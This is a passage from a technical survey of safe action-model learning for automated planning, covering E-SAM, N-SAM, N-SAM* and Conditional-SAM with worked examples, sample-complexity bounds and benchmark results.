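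Sometimes the records run out before they settle a clause. PDDL, as used for classical planning, has no way to write that one of two effects will occur, so E-SAM replaces the action with several proxy actions. A proxy action is a restricted version of the original that a planner can use only where the outcome is certain. In Juba and colleagues' construction, each proxy action deals with an unsettled clause in one of two ways:

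- It merges the parameters in the clause, so that they must all take the same object, and lists the resulting literal as an effect.
- It keeps the parameters separate and requires every literal in the clause to be true beforehand.

Before the deciding observation, the valve operation has one unsettled clause and therefore two proxy actions. The first takes the same valve for both parameters and opens it. The second takes two different valves, requires both to be open already, and changes nothing. After a planner finds a plan, the system replaces each proxy action with the original action.

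E-SAM stays safe because the uncertainty about effects doesn't change the outcome in either version. If the parameters are merged, every alternative in the clause refers to the same object, so that object acquires the property whichever alternative is true. If the literals are already true, none of the possible effects would change the state. The proxy action therefore predicts exactly the state that the real action produces, and its preconditions are at least as strict as the real ones.

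Juba and colleagues also prove a strength theorem for E-SAM, but their pseudocode does not quite achieve it when clauses overlap. Suppose an operation on three valves has two unsettled clauses, one with the alternatives L(x) and L(y) and the other with L(x) and L(z), where L means that a valve is open. Let x and y be the same closed valve, and let z be a different valve that is already open. The closed valve must open because of the first clause, and the open valve stays open, so the outcome is certain. However, the proxy action that merges x and y requires both literals of the second clause, and L(x) is false while that valve is closed. No other proxy action fits this case, so the model forbids the operation even though its result is known. To fix this, the proxy action can omit a required literal whenever a merged clause already guarantees it.

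The number of proxy actions can become a practical problem because it doubles with each unsettled clause. Ten such clauses turn one action into 1,024. The learning takes only polynomial time, and the growth comes entirely from translating the clauses into PDDL. Juba and colleagues suggest giving the clauses to a conformant planner instead, which looks for a plan that works under every possibility the clauses leave open. More varied records would also help by settling some of the clauses.

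## Learning numeric conditions: N-SAM and N-SAM*

SAM and E-SAM describe a state using only true-or-false facts. Many applications also depend on quantities, such as the fuel left in a tank, the number of workers at a site or the money spent. Numeric planning adds these to the state. PDDL 2.1, an extension of the planning language, represents each quantity as a function with a numeric value that actions can test and change.

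Mordoch, Juba and Stern (2023), in *Learning Safe Numeric Action Models*, extended SAM to such domains with an algorithm called N-SAM, for Numeric SAM. In the July 2025 revision of *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models*, Mordoch and colleagues added a stronger version, N-SAM*. One of their examples comes from Farmland, a test domain in which an agent moves workers between farms. The action move-slow(f1, f2) moves one worker from farm f1 to farm f2. If x(f) is the number of workers at farm f, its real action model is:

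| | True-or-false part | Numeric part |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | f1 is adjacent to f2 | x(f1) ≥ 1 |
| Effects | none | x(f1) falls by 1; x(f2) rises by 1 |

The domain also has a cost function, which move-slow neither tests nor changes. The learner is not given this information, so it has to include every function that fits the action's parameters, here x(f1), x(f2) and cost. Each recorded execution therefore gives a point with three coordinates, such as (2, 0, 1) for two workers at f1, none at f2 and a cost of 1.

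N-SAM uses SAM to learn the true-or-false part. The numeric part is harder because a quantity can take infinitely many values, and the records can't cover them all.

### Learning from successes alone

As before, the records contain only successful executions, a setting learning theorists call learning from positive examples. Formally, c is the unknown set of states where the action is possible, and a random source draws examples from c. With probability at least 1−δ, the learner must return a set h that contains no state outside c and that contains a new example from the same source with probability at least 1−ε.

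Requiring h to stay inside c corresponds to safety, and the condition on new examples corresponds to approximate completeness. In *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?*, Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026) point out that Leslie Valiant set the same two requirements in his 1984 paper, the usual reference for "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. In the version that became standard, the learner also sees negative examples, and h may wrongly include points as well as wrongly exclude them.

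Mordoch and colleagues prove that learning safe preconditions is at least as hard as this task. They construct a domain with one action and a flag that is off at the start. The action switches the flag on, and the goal is always to have it on.

1. Turn each positive example into a one-step trajectory: the agent starts at that point with the flag off, takes the action, and ends with the flag on.
2. Give these trajectories to a safe action model learner, and use the precondition it learns as the set h.
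3. Because the learned model is safe, h contains no state where the action is impossible.
4. No problem in this domain has a solution without the action. A model that solves a share 1−ε of the problems must therefore allow the action at a share 1−ε of the points.

A safe and approximately complete learner could thus also learn the conditions from positive examples, with the same amount of data. So if a family of conditions cannot be learned this way, no safe learner can be approximately complete for it.

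### Why even x ≤ y is out of reach

Mordoch and colleagues conclude from known results in learning theory that no safe learner can be approximately complete for single linear inequalities in two variables, such as x ≤ y. The difficulty is that the learner must allow for every inequality of the form ax + by ≤ c. It would need no records if it already knew the condition was x ≤ y.

*Learning Numeric Planning Domain Models From Positive Observations* (Watted, Mordoch and Stern, 2026) illustrates the problem with a circle. In its example, an action requires x ≥ y, and the states in which agents use it are spread evenly along the part of the circle where this holds. For any point on that arc that is not in the records, a straight line can separate a small piece of the circle around the point from all the recorded states. The records are therefore compatible with that line being the real precondition,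 in which case the action would fail at that point. A learner that must be safe in every such case has to forbid the action there. Since a new state will almost certainly not coincide with a recorded one, the learned model fails on practically every new problem, however many records it was trained on.

Whether a learner can handle a family of sets depends on whether the family's VC dimension is still finite after all finite intersections of its members are added. Hanneke and colleagues attribute this general test to Natarajan, Shvaytser and Kivinen. The VC dimension is the largest number of points from which a family can pick out every possible selection. Intersections matter because a safe learner may allow only the states that every remaining candidate allows. Half-planes, the sets that a linear inequality in two variables describes, have VC dimension three, but their intersections include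 all convex polygons. A convex polygon can pick out any selection from a finite set of points on a circle, however large the set, so the enlarged family has infinite VC dimension.

| Family of conditions | VC dimension | With intersections added | Learnable from successes alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear inequality in x and y | 3 | infinite | no |
| x ≤ a or x ≥ b | 2 | infinite | no |
| Separate upper and lower bounds on n quantities | 2n | 2n | yes |

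All three families are learnable from positive and negative examples if some errors are permitted. The second falls under another negative result that Mordoch and colleagues use, on disjunctions of two inequalities. For example, if a machine works only when its temperature is either low or high, the forbidden range might lie between any two recorded temperatures, so a safe learner can never assume that the machine works at the temperatures between them.

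Separate bounds on each quantity are learnable because the learner can return the smallest box that contains all the points. The box has 2n sides. For each side, consider the most extreme values in that direction, enough of them to have probability ε/(2n). If the records include at least one point from each of these strips, the box misses new examples with probability at most ε. A given strip receives none of m points with probability at most (1 − ε/(2n))^m, so by the union bound it is enough to have

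m ≥ (2n/ε) · ln(2n/δ).

For the three functions of move-slow and ε = δ = 0.05, this comes to 575 recorded executions.

The two known ways around the negative results both change the problem. Hanneke and colleagues show that linear inequalities become learnable in any number of dimensions if the learner can also ask whether particular points are positive, which in planning means asking whether an action would work in a state it chooses. An agent that must avoid failures cannot find out by trying the action, although a human expert might be able to answer. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2025) instead lets the learner draw unlabelled examples from a reference distribution, and assumes that the real distribution never gives a set of cases much more weight than the reference distribution does. Every family with a finite VC dimension then becomes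 learnable. But the guarantee limits the overall error rate and permits some false positives, so a learned model could still allow an impossible action.

### How N-SAM learns

N-SAM assumes that an action's numeric preconditions are linear inequalities that must all hold, and that each of its numeric effects is a linear function of the values before the action. These assumptions cover most of the domains in past numeric planning competitions. They also allow conditions such as x ≤ y, so N-SAM cannot have a general bound like SAM's, which is 412 trajectories for the delivery domain. N-SAM guarantees safety, but Mordoch and colleagues stated in 2023 that it has no good worst-case bound on the data it needs.

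For each action, N-SAM makes one table of the values before every recorded execution and another of the values after it. The numeric precondition is the convex hull of the points in the first table, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. In two dimensions, this is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. A standard program returns the hull as a list of linear inequalities, one for each face, and N-SAM writes these into the model.

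The convex hull is the numeric counterpart of SAM's rule for literals. It contains the states that satisfy every linear inequality that holds in every record.

The hull is a safe precondition because the action is possible in every state it contains. If two states satisfy a linear inequality, so does every state on the straight line between them. The states that satisfy all the real preconditions therefore form a convex set. This set contains every recorded state, so it also contains their convex hull. The same argument applies to nonlinear preconditions that define a convex set.

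N-SAM learns the effects by linear regression. For the number of workers at f1 after move-slow, it solves

x′(f1) = w₀ + w₁·x(f1) + w₂·x(f2) + w₃·cost,

with one equation for each recorded execution. The correct solution is w₀ = −1, w₁ = 1 and zero for the other two weights. With four unknown weights, the learner needs four independent equations to find a unique solution.

In general, an action with n relevant functions needs n+1 affinely independent records. Three points are affinely independent if they do not lie on one line, and four if they do not lie in one plane. The hull needs the same number, because fewer points do not enclose any volume in n dimensions. If an action has too few such records, N-SAM marks it as unsafe and the planner cannot use it at all. (The published pseudocode compares the rank of the table with n+1, which a table of n columns can never reach. The comparison makes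 sense once the table has an extra column of ones for w₀.)

Some functions depend on each other. On a two-way road, for example, the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A, so the points never span all the dimensions. Mordoch and colleagues describe a preprocessing step that finds functions that are constant or depend linearly on others, turns each dependency into an equality precondition, and leaves these functions out of the hull.

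Effects are much easier to learn than preconditions. The number of trajectories needed to learn effects depends on the VC dimension of a family of sets derived from the possible effects. For linear functions of k quantities, this dimension grows no faster than k².

### Polynomial conditions

N-SAM can also learn polynomial preconditions and effects if a person supplies the highest degree. It treats each product of functions as a new function. With x = 3, y = 5 and degree 2, it adds xy = 15, x² = 9 and y² = 25 to the table. A polynomial inequality of degree 2 in x and y is linear in these five values, so the safety proof still applies.

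However, the table grows quickly. Zenotravel, an air travel domain with fuel and passengers, has actions with up to nine relevant functions. At degree 2, nine functions become 54, so N-SAM needs 55 affinely independent records before it can use such an action.

The larger family of conditions also limits how far the learner can generalise. Quadratic inequalities can express disjunctions. For example, x² − 10x + 21 ≥ 0 holds exactly when x ≤ 3 or x ≥ 7. They can also require a state to be at least a certain distance from some point p. If p is not in the records and the distance is small enough, every record satisfies this condition, so the learner cannot rule it out as a precondition and must forbid the action at p. With all the squares and products in the table, N-SAM can therefore allow an action only with the exact combinations of values in the records. Knowing in advance which products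 matter can avoid this.

### N-SAM* with three records

N-SAM* is designed for actions with fewer than n+1 independent records. Mordoch and colleagues illustrate it with three executions of move-slow, recorded at the points (2, 0, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (11, 0, 0). With three functions, N-SAM needs four independent points, so it rejects the action. The example assumes N-SAM without the preparatory step for dependent functions, which would help here because one of the functions is constant. Yet the action works at the three recorded points and, by convexity, everywhere on the triangle between them.

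N-SAM* finds this triangle by working in fewer dimensions:

1. **Shift.** Subtract the first point from all three, which gives (0, 0, 0), (−1, 0, 0) and (9, 0, −1).
2. **Find a basis.** Look for perpendicular directions of length one that span the shifted points. The Gram–Schmidt process, a standard method in linear algebra, gives (−1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −1). The one remaining direction, (0, 1, 0), is the one in which the records never vary.
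3. **Project.** Describe each point by its coordinates along the two basis directions. These are u = 2 − x(f1) and v = 1 − cost, and the points become (0, 0), (1, 0) and (−9, 1).
4. **Take the hull.** In two dimensions, three points are enough. Their hull is a triangle with the inequalities v ≥ 0, u + 9v ≥ 0 and u + 10v ≤ 1.
5. **Fix the remaining direction.** Add the precondition x(f2) = 0, because no record shows what happens when f2 already has workers.

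In terms of the original functions, the learned numeric preconditions are

x(f2) = 0, cost ≤ 1, x(f1) + 9·cost ≤ 11, x(f1) + 10·cost ≥ 11.

The real action requires only x(f1) ≥ 1. The learned version allows (1.5, 0, 1), which Mordoch and colleagues give as an example of a state that N-SAM* can safely add. But farms have whole numbers of workers, and if costs are also whole numbers, only the three recorded states meet the learned conditions.

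The effects no longer have a unique solution, since there are four weights and only three equations. N-SAM* may use any solution that fits the records perfectly. In all three records, the number of workers at f2 rises from 0 to 1, so the learner might conclude that the action sets x(f2) to 1 or that it adds 1 to x(f2). These effects differ only when f2 already has workers, and the precondition x(f2) = 0 excludes those states. More generally, two linear rules that agree at every recorded point also agree on every weighted average of those points, and the preconditions allow only those averages. SAM's preconditions likewise exclude the states where an effect it missed would make a difference.

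An action with a single record also appears in the model, but a planner can use it only when every relevant function has exactly the recorded value. The two algorithms usually perform about equally well, because most actions soon have enough independent records. The main exception is Zenotravel, where after four trajectories N-SAM*'s model allowed 56% of the action applications that were actually possible in the test set and N-SAM's allowed none. With few trajectories, planners solved 75% of the test problems using models from N-SAM* and none using models from N-SAM.

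### What "optimal" means

Mordoch and colleagues prove that N-SAM* is optimal, meaning that no safe model learned from the same trajectories allows an action in a state where the N-SAM* model forbids it. The argument is the same as for SAM's strength theorem, with inequalities in place of literals. Every record satisfies every learned inequality, so any of these inequalities could be a real precondition. For a learned equality such as x(f2) = 0, the real precondition could be x(f2) ≤ 0, which every record also satisfies. As with SAM, the theorem applies only to learners that must be safe in every world compatible with the records.

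They also describe this result as optimal sample complexity, but the theorem does not establish how much data N-SAM* needs. With the records on the circle, every safe learner fails on practically every new problem, so N-SAM* does too, even though it is optimal.

The result also depends on what the learner assumes about preconditions. If it knew that move-slow has only separate bounds on each function, it could allow the whole box around the three points, with x(f1) from 1 to 11, x(f2) = 0 and cost from 0 to 1. The box contains 22 whole-number states instead of three, including (5, 0, 1). Allowing the box would be just as safe under this assumption, and the three records determine the effects throughout it because they determine the effects on the whole plane x(f2) = 0. N-SAM* has to forbid (5, 0, 1) because a sloping boundary might separate it from the records.

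A restrictive model can still be good enough for planning. In Farmland, the models both algorithms learned from 80 trajectories allowed only about 35% of the possible applications in the test set. Yet in their own tests, Watted and colleagues solved 95% of the Farmland problems with N-SAM models learned from 50 trajectories. A planner needs only one permitted route to the goal, and it can often avoid the states where the model is too strict.

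### The cost of the hull

The running time of both algorithms grows exponentially with the number of relevant functions because they compute the hull. For N records and n ≥ 4 functions, it grows roughly as N^⌊n/2⌋ / ⌊n/2⌋!, where the brackets mean rounding down. With 1,000 records, this expression is 500,000 for four functions and about 42 billion for eight.

Mordoch and colleagues computed the hulls with Qhull, which cannot handle more than eight dimensions. Zenotravel has 54 once the products are included, and a polynomial version of Driverlog, a delivery domain, has 20. For these two domains, they told the learners which functions and products each action uses, but not their signs or coefficients. This reduced the maximum to five dimensions in Zenotravel and three in Driverlog. The results and the safety guarantee in these domains therefore rely on knowledge that an engineer would have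 to supply. If the list omitted a product that a real precondition uses, the hull would place no limit on that product.

The learned models can also be very large. In Satellite, a domain about scheduling observations from space, Watted and colleagues found that the N-SAM models learned from 50 trajectories had an average of 3,307 numeric preconditions, while the real model has two. More records can add more faces to the hull, and they observed that planners sometimes solved fewer problems after more training because the planners ran out of time on the more complex models.

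Watted and colleagues also propose SAM-SVM, an alternative without the safety guarantee. It creates negative examples, either by generating points just outside the hull or by using recorded states where the agent took a different action, and then fits linear boundaries between these and the recorded positive examples. Their combined method tries the safe model first and uses the SAM-SVM model only if the planner finds no plan.

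### Whether safety survives rounding

The safety proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, and this can matter. Mordoch and colleagues print the last inequality from the move-slow example with coefficients rounded to two decimals, as 0.10u + 0.99v ≤ 0.10. At a cost of zero, the exact inequality holds only with at least 11 workers at f1, but the rounded one also holds with 10.9. Rounding therefore adds states to the hull that the records do not justify. This is harmless for an action that really needs only one worker, but the learner cannot infer that from the records.

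Errors in the effects are easier to bound within a single step. Mordoch and colleagues proved in 2023 that if the learned effects are within ε of the truth at every recorded state, they are within ε throughout the hull. The error at a weighted average of recorded states is the same weighted average of the errors at those states, so it cannot exceed the largest of those errors.

They bound the total error over a whole plan by ε times the number of steps. This is correct for actions like move-slow, which add or subtract fixed amounts. But an action that doubles a quantity also doubles any error already in it, so after ten such steps the error could reach 1,023ε instead of 10ε. The bound therefore also requires the assumption that actions do not magnify differences between states.

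In the 2025 revision, Mordoch and colleagues give conditions under which plans remain executable despite rounding. If no plan has more than ℓ steps and each step adds an error of at most ε, every recorded state must lie at least ℓ·ε inside the boundary of the real preconditions. The hull then lies at least as far inside, so an action is still possible when the real state drifts up to ℓ·ε from the predicted one. The plan is certain to reach its goal only if the goal does not involve numbers.

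A learner cannot check this condition, because it does not know the real boundary. Ordinary records can also violate it. In the move-slow example, the execution at (1, 0, 1) took the only worker from f1, so it lies on the boundary of x(f1) ≥ 1. The same happens in any domain where agents use up the last unit of a resource.

Mordoch and colleagues tested the effect of precision in Zenotravel by running N-SAM* with one, two, four and eight decimal digits. They expected lower coverage with one or two digits, since errors accumulate over longer plans. They found no noticeable improvement from four digits to eight. This suggests that four digits are enough to solve problems in that domain, but it is weaker evidence about safety, because both the planners and VAL, the program that checked the plans, accepted numerical deviations of up to 0.1.

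In these experiments, neither algorithm produced a plan that failed the check. Watted and colleagues later found an exception in a domain based on the video game Minecraft, where 13% of N-SAM's results were false plans, which VAL rejected when checking them against the real model. They attribute this to rounding errors that built up inside the planners until they exceeded the tolerance. The same plans also failed against the learned model, so the planners had returned plans that the learned model did not allow. Checking each plan against the learned model before execution would have caught these failures without requiring knowledge of the real model.

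## Learning conditional effects and disjunctive conditions

In the delivery domain, loading a package always has the same effects, but many actions have effects that vary. A conditional effect occurs only when a particular condition holds. In *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects*, Mordoch and colleagues give the example of a medicine that cures the flu in every patient who takes it but also causes an allergic reaction in patients with a rare blood type.

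An effect is a pair ⟨c, e⟩, meaning that if c holds before the action, e holds after it. Here c is the trigger, which Mordoch and colleagues call the antecedent. An unconditional effect has the trigger "true", which always holds.

An engineer could avoid conditional effects by writing a separate action for each case, such as one medicine action for rare blood and another for common blood. Stern and Juba pointed out in 2017 that this can make the planning problem much larger. A learner can't separate the cases this way, because its log contains a single action, "give the medicine", for both kinds of patient.

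### How a conditional effect defeats SAM

Suppose three facts describe a patient: whether the patient has the flu, has rare blood, and is having an allergic reaction. The log contains two treatments. The first patient had the flu, common blood and no reaction, and the medicine cured the flu. The second had the flu and rare blood, and was already having a reaction. The medicine also cured this patient's flu, and the reaction continued.

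The two patients differ in blood type and in whether they had a reaction, so SAM deletes all preconditions about both. Its model lets anyone with the flu take the medicine and predicts that the only effect is a cure. This prediction is wrong for a patient with a rare blood type who has not yet had a reaction.

SAM's safety proof relied on the fact that any effect SAM missed was already true before every recorded execution, so SAM would keep it as a precondition. A conditional effect breaks that argument because it can be false after some executions, as it was for the first patient. A log that showed a reaction beginning would not help, because SAM would then predict a reaction for every patient.

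### Conditional-SAM

Mordoch and colleagues knew of earlier learners for conditional effects, but of none that guaranteed safety. Their own algorithm, Conditional-SAM, makes three assumptions besides those of classical planning:

1. The trajectories show every fact and contain no errors.
2. Each action has at most one trigger for each result.
3. No trigger contains more than n literals, and a person tells the learner what n is.

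For every action and every literal that the action might bring about, the learner keeps a set of possible triggers. At the start this set holds "true" and every conjunction of up to n literals. Juba and colleagues had sketched such a list in 2021. Conditional-SAM then applies four rules to each action triplet ⟨s, a, s′⟩:

1. A literal missing from s is not a precondition.
2. If a literal is missing from s′, no conjunction that was true in s can be its trigger.
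3. If a literal is in s′ but not in s, it is a result of the action, and its trigger was true in s.
4. In that same case, no conjunction that was false in s can be its trigger.

The first three rules extend SAM's rules. The fourth depends on the second assumption, because if a result had two triggers, one could be false while the other caused the result.

With n = 1, the allergic reaction starts with seven possible triggers: "true", the three facts, and their negations. The table shows how adding a third patient to the log affects them.

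| Patient before treatment | Reaction afterwards? | Possible triggers left |
|---|---|---|
| flu, common blood, no reaction | no | no flu; rare blood; reaction already present |
| flu, rare blood, reaction already present | yes, as before | the same three |
| flu, rare blood, no reaction | yes, new | rare blood |

After two patients, the model allows the medicine only for the two kinds of patient in the log. It excludes patients with rare blood and no reaction because rare blood is still a possible trigger. It also excludes patients with common blood who already have a reaction, because nothing in the log rules out that the medicine would end their reaction.

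The third patient shows what triggers the reaction. The model now allows the medicine for patients with rare blood and correctly predicts that they will react. Mordoch and colleagues write that a safe model would never permit the medicine in such cases, but that does not follow from their definition, because the real model is safe with respect to itself and permits the medicine. A planner using either model will avoid the reaction only if the goal or some other constraint excludes it.

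### When several triggers remain

Often the records do not narrow the set to one trigger. For a result l that has appeared in the records, Conditional-SAM then writes an effect that requires all the remaining triggers at once, and adds this precondition to the action:

l already holds, or none of the possible triggers holds, or all of them hold.

If l has never appeared as a result, the model has no effect that produces it, so the learner drops the last option. The action is then possible only where l already holds or no trigger holds.

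Mordoch and colleagues give an example with three facts, l₁, l₂ and l₃. The action has no preconditions of its own and can change only l₁. The possible triggers for l₁ are l₂ and l₃. When n = 1, two records are enough to narrow the triggers for l₁ to these two. In one, l₂ and l₃ are both true and l₁ becomes true. In the other, all three facts are false and nothing changes. For the action in the example, the learned precondition is

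l₁ ∨ (¬l₂ ∧ ¬l₃) ∨ (l₂ ∧ l₃),

and the learned effect is that l₁ becomes true when l₂ and l₃ both hold.

| State before the action | Allowed? | Value of l₁ afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| l₁ true (four states) | yes | true |
| l₁ false, l₂ and l₃ both false | yes | false |
| l₁ false, l₂ and l₃ both true | yes | true |
| l₁ false, only l₂ true | no | depends on the real trigger |
| l₁ false, only l₃ true | no | depends on the real trigger |

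The learned effect cannot be the real one, because its trigger has two literals and a real trigger here has at most one. But the two effects differ only in the last two states, where the model forbids the action. One record from either of these states would determine the real trigger. If l₁ becomes true when only l₂ holds, rule 4 eliminates l₃, and if l₁ stays false, rule 2 eliminates l₂.

The proof of safety is similar. The rules never eliminate the real trigger, because rule 2 removes only conjunctions that held without producing the result, and rule 4 removes only conjunctions that were false when the result appeared. Each result therefore has three possibilities in any state the model allows.

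- The result already holds, so its trigger makes no difference.
- None of the possible triggers holds. The real trigger is one of them, so the result does not occur, and the model does not predict it.
- All the possible triggers hold. The real one therefore does too, and the result occurs as predicted.

The published proof explicitly addresses only effects that the learner has never observed, but this argument also covers effects whose conditions the learner has not determined.

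### Effects on every object of a kind

Conditional-SAM also works with lifted actions. Like SAM, it uses parameter-bound literals and assumes injective binding, but its triggers can also refer to objects that are not among the action's parameters. In a 2023 workshop version of the work, Mordoch and colleagues add an action to the delivery domain that unloads everything. For every package, if it is on the truck, the action moves it to the truck's current location. The action's parameters are only the truck and the place, and this universal effect introduces its own variable for the package.

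A single execution can teach the learner a lot about such an effect because each package is a separate test. Suppose the truck is at B with one package on board, and another package is at A. After the action, the first package is at B and the second is still at A. With n = 1, the first package leaves four possible triggers for being at the truck's location: "true", the truck being there, the package not being there, and the package being on the truck. The first three were also true of the second package, which did not move, so Rule 2 eliminates them and leaves only the real trigger.

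A person must specify how many extra variables an effect may use and their types. Mordoch and colleagues consider effects with more than two such variables rare. Uncertainty about universal effects also makes the learned preconditions longer. The planner must check for every package, rather than for one object, that it is already at the place or that none or all of the possible triggers hold for it.

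### How many trajectories are enough

For a domain with |F| facts and |A| actions, Mordoch and colleagues prove that Conditional-SAM is approximately complete if the number of trajectories satisfies

m ≥ ( |F||A| · (ln 3 + K · ln 4) + ln(1/δ) ) / ε,

where K = (2|F|e/n)ⁿ and e ≈ 2.718 is the base of the natural logarithm.

The proof follows the one for SAM. When the learner processes a recorded step, it deletes any precondition or possible trigger that would have ruled the step out, and a union bound then covers every model the learner could output. The term with ln 3 comes from the number of sets of preconditions, and the term with K comes from the number of sets of possible triggers. The K term is much larger because any subset of the conjunctions might remain for each of the 2|F| literals and each action.

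With ten facts, five actions and ε = δ = 0.05, the requirement grows quickly with n:

| Longest trigger, n | Possible triggers per result at the start | Trajectories by the formula | With the exact number of triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | about 76,500 | about 30,300 |
| 2 | 201 | about 1.03 million | about 280,000 |
| 3 | 1,161 | about 8.25 million | about 1.61 million |

The last column uses the actual number of conjunctions instead of K, which is an upper estimate of it. For a domain of the same size without conditional effects, SAM's bound is about 2,260 trajectories.

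These figures favor a small n, but the model may be unsafe if n is too small. Suppose the reaction required both rare blood and a lack of sleep, and the learner was told that n = 1. A rested patient with rare blood and a tired patient with common blood both take the medicine without reacting, so the learner rules out rare blood and tiredness as individual triggers. A third patient, who is tired, has rare blood and is already having a reaction, takes the medicine and the reaction continues. After these three records, the model allows the medicine for a tired patient with rare blood and wrongly predicts that no reaction will follow. The safety guarantee therefore depends partly on the person who chooses n. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian, 2026) avoids a fixed limit by letting the agent experiment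 and lengthening a trigger only when shorter ones do not fit.

### Why no safe learner can do much better

Mordoch and colleagues also prove a lower bound for every safe learner. They construct a domain with three kinds of facts. Each action switches on its own "goal" fact and does nothing else, except for one idle action that has no effects. The remaining facts, which no action actually changes, are divided equally into "flags" and "forbidden" facts.

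Each problem starts with all goal facts off, exactly n randomly chosen flags on, and all forbidden facts on except one, also chosen at random. In a fraction 4ε of the problems, the agent must switch on one particular goal fact while leaving the other goal facts and that one forbidden fact off. Only one action can achieve this. As in the lower bound for SAM, all other problems have an empty goal, and their recorded plan is the idle action.

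If a problem's combination of action, forbidden fact and flags does not occur in the records, the action may have a conditional effect that switches on the forbidden fact when these n flags are all on. No record contradicts this, because in every recorded use of the action, either at least one of these flags was off, so the effect was not triggered, or the forbidden fact was already on, so the effect would have been invisible. A safe learner must therefore forbid the action in this problem, which leaves the problem without a plan.

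To fail on at most a share ε of all problems, the learner can miss at most a quarter of the informative ones, so its training trajectories must cover at least three quarters of the combinations. The number of combinations is the number of actions times the number of forbidden facts times the number of ways to choose n flags. With ten actions, ten forbidden facts, ten flags and n = 2, there are 10 · 10 · 45 = 4,500 combinations, of which the trajectories must cover 3,375. At ε = 0.05, only one trajectory in five is informative, so this takes nearly 17,000 trajectories on average, even if no combination repeats.

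The theorem and the last step of its proof print the dependence on n differently, as (|F|/3n)ⁿ and (|F|/3)ⁿ. The counting supports the first form. For any fixed n, both imply that the number of trajectories must grow at least in proportion to

|A| · |F|ⁿ⁺¹ / ε,

which is also how the upper bound grows. Mordoch and colleagues therefore call their bound asymptotically optimal. The constants are far apart, however. For the domain with ten facts of each kind, the formula for Conditional-SAM asks for about 61 million trajectories, over three thousand times as many as the lower bound.

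Without a limit on n, the number of ways to choose the flags can grow exponentially with the number of facts, and so can the amount of data a safe learner needs. This is why Conditional-SAM needs its third assumption.

### Tests on six domains

Realistic records are much easier to learn from than these constructions. Mordoch and colleagues tested Conditional-SAM on six standard domains, with 100 solved problems in each except Nurikabe, a puzzle domain where their planners could solve only 52 within the 60-second limit. They used five-fold cross-validation, dividing the problems into five parts and testing on each part after training on the other four. They then ran two planners, Fast Downward and FF, on the test problems with the learned models and checked the plans with VAL. The table gives the results of the better planner in each domain.

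| Domain | Longest trigger | Solved | Out of time | Planner crashed | Recall of preconditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.99 |
| Maintenance | 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Miconic | 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Citycar | 1 | 25% | 75% | 0% | 0.99 |
| Briefcase | 1 | 16% | 25% | 59% | 1.00 |
| Nurikabe | 3 | none | not given | not given | not given |

(For Briefcase, the text of the paper gives 19% where its table has 16%.)

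Recall here is the share of valid action applications that the learned model allows, measured on the states in the trajectories. It was at least 0.99 wherever Mordoch and colleagues reported it, so the models for Citycar and Briefcase allowed almost everything they should have. In these two domains, the planners ran out of time or memory, and none reported a problem as unsolvable. Mordoch and colleagues suggest that the long universal preconditions overloaded the planners.

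The results in Citycar, a domain about routing cars through a road network, support this explanation. Planners solved fewer problems as the number of training trajectories rose. After one trajectory, the model still lacked the action that destroys a road, which has a universal effect. Adding that action made the model more complete but harder to plan with. For Nurikabe, Mordoch and colleagues can only suggest that the cause is its triggers, which have up to three literals.

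In Satellite, the difficulty at first was missing data. In the workshop version, Mordoch and colleagues report that planners solved 70% of the test problems after one training trajectory, found no plan for 21%, and ran out of time on 9%. The planners solved every problem after 31 trajectories in Satellite and after only one in Maintenance.

The six domains come from a list of twelve with conditional effects. Mordoch and colleagues left out five because the actions in them used features that Conditional-SAM cannot handle, such as nested object types or tests of whether two parameters are the same object. They left out a sixth because their planners could not solve its problems even with the real model.

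### Preconditions with alternatives

SAM and Conditional-SAM both assume that an action's real preconditions are a list of literals that must all hold. But some conditions offer alternatives, as when a clinic requires a patient to be an adult or have a guardian's consent. Such a condition is a clause, and a list of clauses with at most k literals each is a k-CNF (conjunctive normal form) formula.

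Juba and colleagues explain that SAM can learn these preconditions with a small change taken from Valiant's 1984 algorithm for learning conjunctions. The learner starts with every clause of up to k literals as a precondition, instead of every literal. It deletes a clause when all its literals are false before a recorded execution. It never deletes a real clause, so the learned preconditions are at least as strict as the real ones.

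Allowing disjunctive conditions makes the list of candidates longer. Ten facts give 20 literals, but 200 clauses of up to two literals and 1,160 of up to three. Juba and colleagues estimate that the first term of SAM's bound is raised to the kth power. For the delivery domain and k = 2, this would increase the requirement from 412 trajectories to about 6,240.

### Triggers with alternatives

Disjunctive triggers are harder to learn. Mordoch and colleagues extend their example so that the medicine causes a reaction in patients who have rare blood or are sleep-deprived. This makes Rule 4 invalid, because the rule eliminates sleep deprivation as a trigger as soon as a rested patient with rare blood reacts. The learner may then wrongly predict that a sleep-deprived patient with common blood will not react.

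Mordoch and colleagues propose dropping the assumption of a single trigger and starting with CNF formulas, rather than only conjunctions, as possible triggers. They warn that the learner would then have to eliminate every other formula before it could identify the right one. Ten facts give 200 possible clauses of up to two literals, and these can be combined in 2²⁰⁰ ways, although many of the combinations are equivalent.

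Even with unlimited computing time, the records may not contain enough information. Suppose any one of 20 conditions is enough to cause the reaction, and every patient in the log has exactly ten of them, so they all react. A new patient has a different set of ten. Each recorded patient had at least one condition that the new patient lacks, so the log is also consistent with only those conditions causing the reaction, in which case the new patient would stay well. A safe learner cannot predict the outcome, and must forbid the medicine for anyone whose exact combination is not in the log, though there are 184,756 possible combinations of ten. Safe learners fail on disjunctions of numeric inequalities for a similar reason.

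Limiting the number of alternatives in a trigger would help. If a trigger could be a disjunction of at most two conjunctions, the domain with ten facts and n = 2 would have 20,301 possible triggers instead of 201, and the bound on the number of trajectories would grow roughly a hundredfold. Mordoch and colleagues left disjunctive triggers out of their implementation because of the complexity, and noted that none of the available benchmark domains contains any.

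## Learning from partly observed or noisy records

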